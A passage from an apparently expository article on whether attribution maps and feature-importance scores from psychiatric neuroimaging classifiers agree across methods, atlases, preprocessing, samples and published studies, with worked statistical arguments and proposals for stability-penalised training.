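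A better experiment would train each architecture several times and explain every copy with both Grad-CAM and a method that does well in tests where the correct answer is known, such as SmoothGrad. If copies of one architecture agreed while different architectures did not, and this held for both methods, the architectures would probably be using different regions. The existing result shows that similar accuracy does not guarantee similar maps. But it is a poor guide to how often networks agree in general, because the final comparison left out five of the seven networks.

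### Different methods on the same patients

The review by Chan and colleagues contains an even starker disagreement. Its tables list three methods that Zheng's group published in 2024, all applied to 1,604 people from the REST-meta-MDD depression collection using the AAL atlas.

| Method | Top connections for depression |
|---|---|
| Information bottleneck, version 1 | Left gyrus rectus with five regions, including the left cerebellum and right cuneus |
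| Prototypes | Left with right fusiform gyrus, left with right superior parietal gyrus |
| Information bottleneck, version 2 | Left middle temporal gyrus with four regions, including the left fusiform gyrus |

No connection appears in more than one row. An information bottleneck trains the network to find a small part of the brain graph that still predicts the diagnosis. Prototypes are typical examples that the network compares each person with. Each method used its own network, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the network from that of the scoring. But all three used the same number of people from the same collection, so differences between patient samples probably don't explain the lack of overlap.

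The disagreement may arise partly because each method aims to find a small set of connections. When many connections carry similar information, several small sets can predict the diagnosis equally well, and each method needs to find only one.

### Atlases and preprocessing

How researchers clean scans can change the apparent effects of a disorder before anyone trains a classifier. *Resting‐State Hyper‐ and Hypo‐Connectivity in Early Schizophrenia* compared connectivity in patients and controls after cleaning the same scans in different ways. With the Schaefer-100 atlas, which gives 4,950 connections, moderate cleaning left 1,471 significant differences, all in the same direction, while stringent cleaning left 126, all in the opposite direction. Removing the global signal, which is the average over the whole brain, gave 313 differences in one direction and 166 in the other.

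The finer Glasser atlas produced a similar pattern, so the level of cleaning mattered more here than the choice of atlas. Classifiers trained on the moderately and stringently cleaned scans could both perform better than chance, even though their scores supported opposite accounts of the illness. Readers would not see this conflict in a paper that reported only the scores' absolute values.

The atlas mattered more in a comparison of six disorders. In *The Impact of Atlas Parcellation on Functional Connectivity Analysis*, Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025) used seven atlases to study ADHD, autism, schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder, bipolar disorder and depression, with 142 to 513 patients per disorder. They looked for connections that correlated with symptoms, differed between patients and controls, or helped a logistic regression classify people. Abnormal frontal connectivity recurred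 in all six disorders whichever atlas they used, but most other findings depended on the atlas.

In schizophrenia, weaker connections appeared mainly between the parietal lobe and the temporal and limbic lobes with the AAL atlas, but mainly between the limbic lobe and the frontal and parietal lobes with the Brainnetome atlas.

The frontal result is less surprising than it sounds, because Wu and colleagues merged regions into broad lobes or networks before comparing atlases. If 28 of the 90 AAL regions they used count as frontal, 53% of all connections involve at least one frontal region. Connections chosen at random would therefore implicate the frontal lobe in every disorder. A fairer test would compare the proportion of frontal connections among the abnormal ones with the proportion among all connections in that atlas.

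The most encouraging comparison comes from research on depression. In *Comprehensive evaluation of pipelines for classification of psychiatric disorders*, Takahara, Kashiwagi and colleagues (2025) built classifiers using 360 combinations of six methods of dividing the brain, four measures of connectivity, three methods of handling differences between scanning sites and five learning algorithms. They trained each version on a Japanese dataset of 713 people and tested it on another of 449, then swapped the datasets. Testing both ways favours pipelines that work in both directions, a demanding standard because patients in the second dataset were more severely depressed and scanning protocols varied between sites.

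The ten best pipelines classified people in very similar ways, and eight of them also had similar weights. The other two, which derived both the regions and the connectivity measure from the training data, had different weights. Agreement between classifiers' outputs therefore doesn't imply agreement between their explanations.

The similarity of the other eight suggests that successful pipelines can converge on the same connections. But pipelines trained on the same people are also exposed to the same chance patterns and confounds. A stricter test would compare one pipeline's weights from the first dataset with its weights from the second.

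### Training on different people

Tian and Zalesky (2021), in *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, tested how well model weights agree between separate samples of healthy young adults. They repeatedly drew 400 unrelated people, split them into two groups of 200, and trained the same model on each group. The models predicted intelligence or sex from 70,500 connections, measured over about an hour of resting scans per person. The researchers compared the two sets of weights with an intraclass correlation, which here equals the ordinary correlation between them.

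The table gives averages over 100 splits for ridge regression, a linear model. Activation patterns are the weights after Haufe's transformation.

| Predicted trait | Correlation between predicted and actual values | Reliability of weights | Reliability of activation patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence (reasoning) | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Crystallised intelligence (vocabulary) | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
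| Overall cognition | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Sex | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.53 |

The poor reliability came from changing the people in the training sample, not from random variation in training. When Tian and Zalesky retrained ridge regression on the same people from different random starts, the weights correlated above 0.99. The connectivity measurements don't fully explain the poor reliability either, because the same scans gave much more reliable weights for predicting sex.

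Lasso regression, which tends to keep only one of several similar connections, was much less reliable than ridge regression, at 0.01 to 0.04 for the cognitive traits. Activation patterns were more reliable on average, but their reliability varied greatly from split to split. Testing each connection separately gave the most reliable untransformed scores, though their reliability also stayed below 0.4 for the cognitive traits.

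Adding up the weights by region did not solve the problem. In a typical split for fluid intelligence, the activation patterns had positive weights in the temporal cortex for one group and in the prefrontal cortex and striatum for the other, so each group would have supported a different account of where intelligence resides.

Many papers claim much higher reliability because they compare weights between cross-validation folds. Tian and Zalesky got values above 0.98 that way. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight ninths of their people. If each weight were a simple average over people, and every true weight were zero, this overlap alone would produce a correlation of 0.89. Agreement between folds is therefore almost no evidence that a new group of patients would give the same regions.

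Tian and Zalesky caution that their results may not extend to psychiatric diagnosis, but the strength of the signal is comparable. Li and colleagues classified autism from resting scans with 63% accuracy. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32 between the model's output and the diagnosis, which equals the best of the cognitive results. Unless diagnosis behaves quite differently from cognition, a classifier trained on 200 people is likely to have similarly unreliable weights.

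Doubling the sample to 400 people per group helped only modestly. In *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023) used a much larger sample of 5,260 American children, with about 2,600 in each half. They kept each scanning site in one half, so the halves differed in scanners as well as people. Activation patterns had average reliabilities of 0.75 for cognitive measures, 0.57 for personality and 0.53 for mental health, but the untransformed weights were still unreliable.

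The figure for mental health is the most relevant to psychiatry, though it concerns symptom scores in a general sample of children, not diagnoses. If region scores were equally reliable, two studies with 2,600 people each would share about three of their top ten regions. Agreement would be higher if diagnosed patients differ more from controls than children with high symptom scores do from other children, which they may. But Matsubara and colleagues had only 165 people for schizophrenia, and most psychiatric datasets are far smaller than 2,600.

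### Whether accurate models have more reliable scores

Tian and Zalesky found a trade-off between accuracy and reliability. When they divided the brain into 300 components instead of 15, predictions improved, but the reliability of the weights fell from above 0.3 to below 0.1. When Chen and colleagues compared 36 traits, however, they found that the better a model predicted a trait, the more reliable its scores were.

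A trait strongly linked to connectivity gives a clear signal in any sample, which improves both prediction and reliability. Dividing the brain more finely adds information about the same trait but spreads it over thousands of similar connections, whose individual weights are hard to estimate reliably. Chen and colleagues also compared learning algorithms for the same kind of trait and found no clear relationship between accuracy and reliability. Researchers therefore can't assume that the most accurate of several classifiers has the most stable explanation.

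Chen and colleagues also prove that reliable scores can be wrong. Let $f_S$ be the scores from sample $S$, $\bar f$ their average over all possible samples, and $f^*$ the correct scores. Then

$$\mathbb E\lVert f_S-f^*\rVert^2=\lVert\bar f-f^*\rVert^2+\mathbb E\lVert f_S-\bar f\rVert^2$$

Larger samples usually shrink the last term, which measures instability, but they may not change the term before it, which is bias. Suppose a region's correct score is 0, but head movement gives it an average score of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between samples. The expected squared error is 1.01, and perfect stability would remove only 0.01.

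### Agreement between published studies

Chan and colleagues compared the top features of 65 studies that used graph neural networks on resting scans. The table shows the regions they found in several studies of the same disorder. The counts add up to more than 65 because some studies covered more than one disorder.

| Disorder | Studies | Regions that recurred |
|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 4 | Middle frontal gyrus |
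| Autism | 42 | Precuneus, superior temporal gyrus, thalamus, prefrontal cortex, cingulate cortex |
| Depression | 20 | Pallidum, lingual gyrus, precentral gyrus, superior frontal gyrus, thalamus |
| Schizophrenia | 11 | Medial superior frontal gyrus, left lingual gyrus, left calcarine fissure, anterior cingulate, middle frontal gyrus |

"Recurred" overstates the agreement for some of these regions. The depression regions appeared in only a few of the 20 studies. For autism, the review's tables contain 25 region-level results, seven of which include the precuneus. If 25 studies each named four or five regions at random from a list of 50, there would be about a one-in-four chance that some region appeared at least seven times.

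The seven results are also less independent than they look. Six come from the original ABIDE collection and the seventh from its successor, ABIDE II. None of the five results from other autism datasets includes the precuneus. The thalamus appears in five results, but two of these are identical lists by the same lead author, using the same 871 people. One of the other three comes from a different dataset, so the thalamus has slightly broader support in that respect.

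Studies that use the same pooled dataset also share its flaws. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that top features from pooled data are biased towards the largest site. In ABIDE, the largest site is New York, with 184 people. Dozens of studies could therefore agree about autism partly because data from the same scanner influenced all their models.

The reviewers conclude that regions are more robust than connections, because they found almost no connection that recurred between studies. Some of this gap is due to chance, since there are far fewer regions than connections. If two lists of ten are drawn at random, an entry on one is 57.5 times as likely to appear on the other when there are 116 regions to choose from as when there are 6,670 connections. A fair comparison would measure how far each kind of overlap exceeds chance.

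The reviewers also seem to have missed at least one match between depression studies. They say no connection appeared in more than one, but their tables list the connection between the left and right superior parietal gyri for both Zheng's prototype method and a model by Kong's group. Both studies used the REST-meta-MDD collection.

Kong's model also highlighted the same six connections in two separate depression datasets, but the kinds of connection involved make this weaker evidence than it seems. Four join a region to its mirror image on the other side of the brain, such as the left and right caudate, and the other two join neighbouring regions. Signals in such pairs are strongly correlated in almost everyone, so the model may tend to highlight connections that the scanner measures well. Its top connections for autism were also mirror-image or neighbouring pairs, which suggests that the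 pattern reflects the model at least as much as it reflects depression.

A schizophrenia model by Zhu's group gives a better example of replication. Applied to two American datasets, it produced lists of six and five regions out of 90. Four regions were on both lists: the left medial superior frontal gyrus, inferior occipital gyrus, precentral gyrus and calcarine fissure. Two random lists of those lengths would share four or more regions about once in 35,000 times. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the overlap, but a confound in both datasets could, and so could a bias in the model towards these regions. Every region on both lists is on the left, which is unexpected given the usual picture of schizophrenia. Running the same model on an unrelated task, such as predicting sex, would show whether it selects these regions regardless of the task.

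Chan and colleagues also looked for regions that recurred across disorders. The thalamus appeared in both autism and depression, and the lingual gyrus in both depression and schizophrenia. They call these potential transdiagnostic biomarkers. Such regions may reflect a problem common to several illnesses, but they could equally reflect another difference between patients and controls, such as restlessness in the scanner.

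Only 6 of the 65 studies used objective measures to check the robustness of their top features. Robustness is hard to check partly because papers report so few of the scores they calculate. One lists ten regions, another thirty, and a third mentions a few in passing, so a region that ranked eleventh can look as if it had no score. Chan and colleagues ask researchers to publish the score of every region, with its sign and preferably for each person. Reviewers could then correlate complete sets of scores instead of comparing short lists, and check whether studies that identify the same region also agree on whether it favours "patient" or "control".

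### Training networks to agree

Researchers can also build stability into training. Chan and colleagues describe networks whose loss function includes a penalty for changing too much when the connectivity matrix changes slightly. Another penalty makes the network represent regions of the same functional module in similar ways. The same idea extends to explanations. If $\bar s_a$ is the average set of region scores at site $a$, training can minimise

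$$L+\lambda\sum_{a<b}\lVert\bar s_a-\bar s_b\rVert^2$$

where $L$ is the usual classification loss and $\lambda$ sets the importance of agreement between sites.

Suppose the thalamus predicts the diagnosis at every hospital, while a visual region does so only in New York because of a quirk of the scanner there. The penalty discourages the network from relying on the visual region, so its predictions may work better at a new hospital.

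The resulting agreement is weak evidence about the disorder, however, because the network was trained to produce it. With a large enough $\lambda$, a network trained on shuffled diagnoses would also produce matching scores at every site. The network can also reduce the penalty by making all its scores small. If patients move more than controls at every site, the penalty does not discourage the network from using movement, and may even favour movement over signs of illness that vary between sites.

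Penalizing differences within a module raises a similar problem. A model trained to treat the regions of the default mode network alike will tend to give them similar scores. If a paper then reports the default mode network as its main finding, that result partly reflects an assumption built into the training.

Agreement is informative where training did not enforce it. Researchers can leave out several sites, train a separate network independently on each, and compare those networks' attribution scores with the original's. They can also repeat the entire procedure with shuffled diagnoses to see how much agreement the penalty produces by itself. They should check accuracy at the unseen sites too, because a network that has discarded useful information to make its maps match will classify new patients less well.
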